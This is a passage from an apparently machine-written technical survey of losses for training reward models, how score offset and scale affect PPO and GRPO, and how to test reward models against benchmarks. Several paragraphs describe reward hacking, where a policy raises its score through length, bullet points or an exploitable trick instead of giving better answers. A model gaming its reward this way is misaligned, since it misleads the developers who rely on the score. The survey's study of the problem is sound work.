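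ListNet was trained on the grades themselves, while RankNet was trained only on which of two grades was higher. A fairer test of the loss would give both the same ranking, or give the pairwise loss the grades as well. The grades also favour models that recognise templates, since four of the five explanations in each group follow fixed patterns. Bailleux and colleagues conclude that listwise losses work best with well-separated quality levels and that pairwise losses handle noisy natural annotations better.

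The spread of the scores needs careful interpretation because ListNet and RankNet have different targets. Bailleux and colleagues treat a wide spread as an advantage because it gives reinforcement learning a stronger signal. But ListNet's best scores at a temperature of 1 are the grades plus a constant, so a ratio near 1 only shows that it came close to its target. The "good" explanations had grades between 0.5 and 0.85 and the "fair" ones between 0.3 and 0.7. Before the adjustments, a good explanation gets the higher grade in 86% of cases, so RankNet's logistic loss for this pair is smallest at a score gap of 1.79, ten times the average difference in grades.

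RankNet's scores should therefore have spread much more widely than the grades, and a ratio of 0.341 suggests that its training stopped well short of the minimum or that its scores were rescaled. The squared-error model's scores also seem too close together. In one example, its scores for the five explanations run from 0.51 down to 0.48 in almost the right order. If the model can tell the explanations apart, stretching its scores would reduce its error.

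Multiplying every score by ten increases the spread tenfold without changing the order or adding information, so a wider spread does not in itself mean better recovery. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, this scaling has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten. Bailleux and colleagues found that reinforcement learning converged in 1,000 steps with ListNet's scores and in 1,800 with RankNet's. To attribute the difference to the loss, they would have to rescale the scores to the same standard deviation or tune the penalty for each reward model.

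Details other than the choice between a pairwise and a listwise loss also matter, as one of their baselines shows. They trained this "binary" model with the Bradley-Terry loss, which for a pair is the same formula as RankNet. Reinforcement learning with it took 3,200 steps, so the number of steps differed more between the two versions of the pairwise loss than between RankNet and ListNet.

### Rankings from a vision-language model

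The experiments in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* isolate the loss better. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked groups of three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how far the task had progressed. One reward model learned from each ranking through the Plackett-Luce likelihood and another through all its pairs, with the same number of queries. Because each reward model trained its own policy as new images came in, the images themselves differed between the two. The table gives the final success rates over five seeds, with standard errors:

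| Images per ranking | Loss | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Plackett-Luce | 74 ± 10.7% | 40 ± 16.4% | 22 ± 5.6% |
| 3 | All pairs | 83 ± 3.4% | 44 ± 18.7% | 36 ± 13.2% |
| 4 | Plackett-Luce | 86 ± 3.7% | 48 ± 19.3% | 41 ± 18.4% |
| 4 | All pairs | 84 ± 9.1% | 52 ± 16.0% | 45 ± 8.2% |
| 5 | Plackett-Luce | 81 ± 10.2% | 54 ± 13.2% | 26 ± 6.2% |
| 5 | All pairs | 89 ± 7.1% | 47 ± 22.0% | 7 ± 4.4% |

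Training on all pairs had the higher average in six of the nine comparisons and Plackett-Luce in three. The only difference with a p-value below 0.05 was on Button Press with five images, at 0.045, and a correction for multiple comparisons raised it to 0.405. The paper presents this result as tentative evidence for the full likelihood, but one such p-value among nine tests is unremarkable. With standard errors this large, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of ten points or more.

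The value of longer rankings is equally uncertain here. A baseline with the same number of queries, but only one pair per query, reached 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks. The best Plackett-Luce result matched or beat this baseline on two of them, but it was the best of three group sizes, and the baseline used only one. With the group size fixed at four, Plackett-Luce averaged 58% over the three tasks, and the baseline averaged 55%. A ranking of four contains six pairs, so a gain of three points is disappointing if the rankings were accurate. The vision-language model may have ranked similar images almost at random.

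When the researchers cut queries to one ranking of three images per round on Drawer Open, the outcome depended mostly on the seed. Plackett-Luce succeeded between 0% and 85% of the time, averaging 49%, and all pairs succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, averaging 55%. Comparing a single run of each would not have shown reliably which method was better.

In the ReNCE experiment on mathematics, a softmax loss did slightly better than pairwise losses, but the experiment trained a policy directly rather than a reward model. None of these results shows that one loss is generally better for training reward models.

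### Matching the loss to the data

The label usually narrows the choice of loss, and the intended use matters most when judges disagree. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each case, assuming a judge has seen every response in the group. If two losses fit, it is worth training both on the same groups, tuning the learning rate and training time for each, and comparing them on held-out prompts over several seeds.

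| Label | Noise and disagreement | Group size | Intended use | Loss to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | Any | 2 | Any | Pairwise (the softmax is identical) |
| Winner only | Mostly independent errors | 3 to 8 | Best-of-N with a similar number of responses | Softmax over the group |
| Winner only | Near-duplicates in the group | 3 to 8 | Any | Softmax after merging the duplicates |
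| Winner only | Labelers often overlook good responses | 3 to 8 | Any | Winner against each loser, averaged over the group |
| Full ranking | Judges who share a standard | Up to about 7 | Any | ListMLE or all pairs |
| Full ranking | Divided judges | Up to about 7 | One response per user | All pairs, averaged over the group |
| Full ranking | Reliable only at the top | 5 or more | Best-of-N | ListMLE, stopped after the reliable places |
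| Grades with meaningful distances | Small errors | Any | Reinforcement learning | ListNet with a tuned temperature |
| Grades that only give an order | Moderate errors | Any | Any | All pairs with different grades |
| Right or wrong | Reliable checker | 4 to 16 | Picking correct answers | Softmax with the other right responses left out, or all right-wrong pairs |

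## Using and testing the scores

Best-of-N sampling requires the least of a reward model, because it depends only on ranking responses correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for this use.

Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, the average score over the responses a policy might give, so the distances between scores matter as well as their order. For example, responses A, B and C might have utilities 2, 1 and 0. One policy always gives B, and another gives A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time.

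| Average over the policy's responses | Always B | A 40%, C 60% |
|---|---|---|
| True utilities of 2, 1 and 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Scores of 7, 6 and 5 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Scores of 9, 1 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

The always-B policy is better. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 preserve this result because they differ from the utilities only by a constant. Scores of 9, 1 and 0.5 are in the right order, so best-of-N sampling would still pick the best response in any sample, but they give the gamble an expected score almost four times that of the always-B policy.

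Training a policy requires more than the correct order of responses, because the policy can't give the best response to every prompt. A penalty limits how far it can drift from its starting point, and one network has to serve all prompts, so training trades gains on some prompts against losses on others. To make these trades correctly, a point of score has to represent the same amount of utility on every prompt. But we can infer utility from choices only in units of the judges' noise. If judges are twice as noisy about poetry as about arithmetic, the score differences for poetry come out half as large, and training gives poetry too little weight.

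Other uses compare a score with a fixed standard. A developer may want to hide every response below a threshold, find the prompts a model answers worst, or let the model decline to answer when nothing it can produce is good enough. These uses need the absolute level of the scores, which the loss does not determine because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the softmax unchanged. If two responses to one prompt have utilities of 2 and 1, and two responses to another have utilities of -1 and -2, a reward model can score both pairs 0.5 and -0.5 without any increase in loss. A threshold of 0 would then reject the response with utility 1 and accept the one with utility -1.

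Deciding whether to refuse doesn't require the level of the scores if judges have compared a refusal, such as "I don't know", with the other responses to the same prompt. The refusal is then one more candidate, and the decision depends only on the order of the scores.

### Offset and scale in PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the policy and makes those that score above a second network's estimate of the expected reward more likely, while limiting how far one update can move the policy. With a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the objective is

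$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[s(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

and the policy that maximises it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the second network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers each response's probability.

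The table shows what both methods do with different scores for A, B and C. The reference policy produces the three responses equally often, $\beta$ is 1, and the GRPO group contains one of each.

| Scores for A, B, C | Best policy under the PPO objective | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.22, 0, -1.22 |
| 7, 6, 5 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.22, 0, -1.22 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 1.22, 0, -1.22 |
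| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.337, 0.333, 0.330 | 1.22, 0, -1.22 |
| 9, 1, 0.5 | 0.999, <0.001, <0.001 | 1.41, -0.64, -0.77 |

The offset cancels in both methods, but in PPO it cancels exactly only for the optimum and for the average update. The second network has to learn each prompt's offset, and until it does, the offsets add noise to the updates. If scores are around 3 for one prompt and -3 for another, and the network still predicts 0 for both, an update raises the probability of every sampled response to the first prompt and lowers that of every sampled response to the second, regardless of quality. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero, but like the 2019 team's normalisation, this doesn't remove the differences between prompts.

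An offset harms both methods when some of the rewards don't come from the reward model. Suppose a program gives a reward of -1 to every response that exceeds the length limit. This is a severe penalty on a prompt whose other responses score around 5, but a bonus on one whose other responses score around -4.

Scale matters in PPO, where doubling all scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. GRPO removes the scale for each prompt separately, so a group whose scores differ by hundredths of a point gets updates as large as one whose scores differ by whole points. If the small differences are errors, GRPO trains on noise. It also gives equal weight to a prompt where the responses range from helpful to dangerous and one where they differ only in punctuation.

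GRPO usually applies the KL penalty separately from the normalised scores. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation $d$ without changing the penalty is roughly equivalent to multiplying the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $d$. In units of the original score, the penalty is therefore weakest for prompts whose responses have the most similar scores.

Neither method corrects the shape of the scores. With scores of 9, 1 and 0.5, the PPO objective puts almost all probability on A, and GRPO lowers B's probability even though B's utility is exactly average.

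### Fixing the level

The simplest way to remove the offset is to score a reference response $y_0$ of known quality for each prompt:

$$\hat u(x,y)=s(x,y)-s(x,y_0)+u(x,y_0).$$

The offset cancels because it appears in both scores. The method assumes that someone knows the utility of $y_0$ on a scale that holds for all prompts, in the same units as the scores, and that the reward model scores $y_0$ correctly relative to the other responses. An error in the score of $y_0$ shifts the result for every response to that prompt, so averaging over several references is safer. A stock phrase such as "I don't know" is easy to use but makes a poor reference, since it is a good reply to an unanswerable question and a bad one to a simple sum.

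A second repair is to ask judges whether a single response is acceptable and add a logistic loss in which the probability of "yes" is $\sigma(s(x,y))$. A score of 0 then means half of the judges would accept the response. As with the "none of these" option, scores are comparable across prompts only if judges apply the same standard to all of them. The method also assumes that judges are as noisy in these judgments as in their comparisons. Fitting a separate slope for the yes/no labels relaxes this assumption.

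Even if the score differences for a prompt are known exactly, estimating the prompt's offset from $n$ yes/no labels on borderline responses gives a standard error of $2/\sqrt n$, or half a point with 16 labels. Collecting 16 labels for every prompt is impractical, so the network has to learn from other prompts which kinds get good responses.

Developers can also add a regression loss on grades. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put two output layers on one network. They trained the first with the pairwise loss on preference data, and the second with squared error on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They aimed to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better responses. On prompts from a dataset not used in training, a larger reward model, used as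 the ground truth, scored responses obtained with the jointly trained model above those obtained with any baseline, in both PPO and best-of-N sampling.

The pairwise loss on the first output depends only on score differences, so joint training doesn't determine that output's level. A developer who needs the level can take it from the second output, or fit $a\,s(x,y)+b$ to the grades with the same $a$ and $b$ for every prompt. Either way, the graders have to mean the same thing by a 4 on every prompt.

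Fitting one calibration curve after training, from score to probability of acceptance, can correct a scale error shared by all prompts, but prompts with different offsets need different curves.

### Learning from the strength of preferences

*ResponseRank*'s loss targets the differences between scores by ranking comparisons by the strength of the preference. The evidence of strength is often comparable only within groups of similar comparisons. For example, a two-second decision may be slow for one annotator and fast for another. *ResponseRank* therefore divides the comparisons into strata, such as all those by one annotator, and ranks them only within each stratum. It assumes that a stronger signal within a stratum means a stronger preference, but doesn't assume anything about how much stronger.

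On synthetic data with known utilities and simulated response times, the method matched pairwise training with 61% to 83% as much data. It was also tested on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison from real annotators. Using the agreement between annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 3.0 points over pairwise training, averaged over 30 seeds. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did not help, perhaps because the annotators also had to fill in categories and justifications, which took time unrelated to the strength of the preference.

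Measuring agreement is expensive because it requires several labels per comparison, and the pairwise baseline did not use it. A fairer comparison would train the pairwise baseline on the share of annotators who preferred each response, which carries some of the same information. In four simulated control tasks, policies trained on the method's rewards generally did better, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

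The method doesn't determine the level, because the prompt offset cancels within each comparison.

#### An ordinal reward model

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) aims at the level as well. Its reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, taken from its probabilities for the nine digits as the next token. For a chosen response with rating probabilities $p_c$ and a rejected one with $p_r$, the model's probability of the observed preference is

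$$P(y_c\succ y_r)=\sum_{k=2}^{9}p_c(k)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}p_r(j),$$

the chance that an independent draw from $p_c$ exceeds one from $p_r$. Training minimises its negative logarithm. In use, the score is the average rating.

This loss alone doesn't determine the level of the scores, even though the scale is bounded. The loss is zero if the model is certain that the chosen response is a 3 and the rejected one a 2, and it is also zero if the model is certain that they are an 8 and a 7. The level has to come from what the language model already associates with the digits, or from additional labels.

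The paper's second step labels responses as good (ratings of 7 to 9), normal (4 to 6) or bad (1 to 3). The training target extends beyond these ranges, so training still rewards raising the better response's score and lowering the worse one's after both are in the right range. The training set can also include preference pairs without quality labels.

With a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered results by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. Quality labels raised accuracy on PPE-Correctness, a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, by 1.1 to 2.1 points at four model sizes. But they slightly lowered the average over all four benchmarks at three of those sizes, which the paper attributes to coarse AI-generated labels. In a role-playing test with finer human labels, the overall result rose from 68.1% to 70.2%. A Bradley-Terry model trained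 on the same mixed data reached 66.3%.

The evidence on calibration is suggestive. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On RewardBench, an older benchmark, it was 26.7% for the baseline, 10.6% for the ordinal model and 5.2% after training with quality labels. However, the paper lists the baseline as Qwen-2.5-32B rather than a Bradley-Terry reward model, so these numbers don't show how much the ordinal design improves on the usual method. In a more direct test, experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The ordinal model scored most of them on the correct side of 5 even before training with quality labels, which moved the two sets' scores towards opposite ends of the scale.

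### A test procedure

Unlike training loss and benchmark accuracy, the following tests show which kind of recovery a reward model achieves. Most of them need new judgments on only a few hundred prompts.

#### Order at the group size in use

A good way to test the scores is to set aside whole prompts before training, sample responses from the policy that will use the scores, and have judges pick the best response in groups as large as those the scores will be used on. The test measures how often the top-scoring response is the judges' choice, and compares that with how often a second judge agrees with the first.

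A large drop in accuracy from training prompts to new ones indicates overfitting, and a large drop from the dataset's responses to the policy's own indicates poor coverage. Razin and colleagues found a clear case of poor coverage. A reward model trained only on responses from the UltraFeedback dataset correctly ordered 76.2% of pairs from that dataset, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. A model trained only on the policy's responses correctly ordered 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's.

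If accuracy is good in pairs but poor in large groups, the model probably overrates a rare kind of response. Suppose that 1% of responses contain a trick that adds an undeserved 5 points to their score. Only 2% of pairs contain such a response, so pairwise accuracy barely drops. But 15% of groups of 16 and 47% of groups of 64 contain one, and it will usually get the highest score in its group.

#### A different third candidate

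To test whether judges' choices fit the softmax model, researchers can ask one group to choose from responses A, B and C, and another to choose from A, B and D. Under the model, the odds of choosing A over B are the same in both groups. This tests the judges rather than the reward model, which implies constant odds because it gives each response a single score.

If adding a third candidate lowers the odds of choosing A over B only when that candidate resembles A, similar responses are splitting the vote. If dissimilar candidates also change the odds, disagreement among judges or unequal variance is a more likely cause, and training on winner labels may produce different scores from training on pairwise comparisons.

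If each group has 200 judgments, with 80 for A and 80 for B, the odds of A over B have to differ between the groups by a factor of about 1.55 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. It is more practical to collect a few judgments on each of many prompts, choose at random whether the third candidate resembles A, and pool the results.

#### A copied candidate

A developer can first score paraphrases of the same response. If their scores differ as much as those of responses with different content, the model is reacting to wording. The developer can then add a copy of A to some of the training groups, collect new labels and retrain on this subset. A's lead over B should stay the same. If it falls by about $\log 2$, or 0.69, as in the earlier example with a reworded response, the copies are splitting A's votes and the developer should merge duplicates before labeling.

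#### Negatives from a different source

To test a reward model, one can compare its accuracy on pairs of responses from the same source with its accuracy on pairs from different sources. The most informative pairs are those in which judges prefer the response from the source that supplied the negatives in training. If the model does well on other pairs but fails on these, it has learned to recognise the source, and its score is mostly a density ratio.

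The way a test set is built can hide this fault. While building *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were worse at rejecting answers with natural mistakes than answers from models told to make subtle errors. They also scored responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favoured responses from the model they were built on. A test set should therefore include natural errors from several models.

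#### A judge with known utility

A developer can choose a utility function that a program can compute, such as the output of an existing reward model, and simulate labels from it with the softmax. The developer can then train on these labels with the planned group size and amount of data, and plot the learned score differences within prompts against the true ones.

Because the labels follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, any failure comes from the training rather than the judges. The points should lie close to a straight line:

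- Wide scatter means too little data or too few links between responses.
- A line that flattens at large differences suggests that training stopped early or that the penalty on large scores is too strong.
- Different slopes for different topics mean that a point of score isn't worth the same everywhere.
- A negative slope suggests a reversed label or, in constructed groups, an uncorrected source of negatives.

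The next step is to break one assumption at a time to see how much each problem would affect the planned training. For instance, one could add near-duplicates, split the simulated judges into two groups with different preferences, or change the shape of the noise.

*ResponseRank* proposes the Pearson distance correlation for such tests. This is the correlation between absolute differences in true utility and absolute differences in score, over random pairs of items. It is 1 if the distances are right up to a common scale, and 0 if the model has learned nothing about them. It ignores which item scores higher, so it needs to be used with a measure of order. For reward models, both items in a pair should come from the same prompt, because otherwise the prompt offsets distort the distances.

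#### Calibration across prompts

To test score differences within a prompt, we can group pairs of responses by predicted win probability and check how often the favoured response wins. If responses with a predicted probability of 90% win only 75% of the time, the score differences are too large, and if they win 97% of the time, the differences are too small. Dividing all scores by one constant may fix either problem.

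To check the level of the scores, one can collect labels for whether each response is acceptable and group the responses by score and topic. If responses with a score of 1 are acceptable 90% of the time in cooking and 40% of the time in tax law, the offsets differ between topics. A model that passes the first check but fails this one is suitable for best-of-N sampling but not for a fixed score threshold.

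#### Utility lost by selection

The last test measures how much quality best-of-N sampling loses when the scores contain errors. For some prompts, judges grade all N responses, and the loss is the highest grade in the group minus the grade of the response the reward model scored highest.

As a benchmark, suppose that utilities are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the score adds an independent normal error of the same size. Such a model orders 75% of pairs correctly. The averages are:

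| Responses sampled | Best utility in the group | Utility of the selected response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 0.69 |

If the loss and the utility of the selected response both grow with N, this indicates ordinary random error, which better data would reduce. If the utility of the selected response falls as N increases while its score keeps rising, the model overrates some unusual responses, and larger samples contain more of them. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern with a competing method when they raised N to 405. If the loss is small despite low accuracy on pairs, most of the errors are between responses of nearly equal quality and do little harm.

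### What benchmark scores predict

Most developers choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of them, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt and is correct only if it gives the one right response the highest score, so guessing at random is right 25% of the time.

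The sixth area, Ties, has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, so Ties tests score differences as well as order. No part of the benchmark tests whether scores are comparable across prompts.

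The benchmark predicts best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select from 16 responses per prompt on seven tasks, and benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with average results. The responses came from a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. With stronger models, more of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice between them revealed less about the reward model.

PPO results were harder to predict. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores over nine tasks. The policy's average before this training was 54.1.

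| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, with similar training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the policy's family, with different training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

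A very low benchmark score reliably predicts a poor PPO result. But among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark score and PPO result have a slightly negative correlation (about -0.26), and the PPO results span only 1.2 points. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy in PPO, although they gave the best results in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reward model's base model and the policy. They advise developers to train their own model with a high-scoring reward model's recipe instead of using that reward model itself.

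#### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin and colleagues offer a reason why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher. Accuracy depends only on order, but the speed of learning depends on how far apart the scores are for responses that the policy is likely to give. They measure this by the reward variance,

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[s(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(s(x,y)-s(x,y'))^2\big].$$

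The offset cancels here too, but multiplying the scores by $a$ multiplies the variance by $a^2$, so comparing reward models requires first putting their scores on a common scale.

The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount provably grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward under the policy, raised to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is. A monotone transform of utility can be almost flat over the policy's usual responses, so training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

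To test this, they treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a method that compares each sampled response with the average of the others. One reward model ranked responses in the same order as the true reward but with much smaller gaps between scores, so it had 100% accuracy and a variance of only 0.11. The policy improved significantly more slowly with this model than with models that had 59% to 66% accuracy on the policy's responses and variances of 0.31 to 0.63. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, -0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and overall accuracy.

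These correlations come from only a few reward models, including the deliberately flattened one, which makes accuracy look like a worse predictor than it usually would be. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, since the true reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate models and sometimes fell. High variance is not enough without accuracy. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the true reward. GRPO rescales the scores in each group to the same standard deviation, so low variance should slow it less, but the rescaling also magnifies errors in the low-variance groups.

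Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and show that some errors speed up learning. In the simplest version of their model, training raises the logit of a response, its input to the policy's softmax, at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(s(y)-\bar s\,\big),$$

where $\bar s$ is the policy's average score. Suppose the average is 0.4, a mediocre response has a score of 0.6 and a probability of 0.5, and the best response has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.01. The push on the mediocre response is 0.1 and the push on the best one is 0.006, so the policy can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score prevents this. Errors on responses that the policy almost never gives, or on bad responses that already score below average, have little effect.

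Shang and colleagues used this analysis to weight ranking errors by how much harm they do. The weighted accuracy usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was weak in some cases.

#### The right choice for the wrong reason

A reward model can also pick the better response because of a feature that merely accompanies quality in the test set. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing between responses. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 on RewardBench 2 and RRM-32B 88.5. The same 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B but got much worse when trained with RRM-32B.

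Lai and colleagues then checked the reasoning behind the correct choices against reference explanations. On RewardBench 2, the reasoning was unsound in 20.1% of cases for Qwen3-14B and 36.7% for RRM-32B. In their example, a model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but does so because the sympathetic reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments can learn to write more bullet points. The comparison involves only two models. Reward models that output a single number have no written reasoning to check, so the closest substitute is to change a response's formatting or length without changing its content and see whether the score changes.

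*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of different sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score mainly by writing longer responses. With the 72-billion-parameter one, response length stayed much more stable and accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems was about 3% higher. RewardBench scores rose with reward model quality overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better policy.

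A benchmark built for a particular use may better predict how well reward models perform in that use. *Cheems* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese reward models, used 26 open models to select from 32 responses, and its scores correlated more strongly with the results than those of two general benchmarks. Versions of the benchmark labeled by GPT-4o instead of people predicted the results less well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its scores match both best-of-N and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks' scores do when the goal is to suit individual users. Both findings come from the benchmarks' own developers, so anyone with a different use in mind still has to run the tests on their own prompts and policy.
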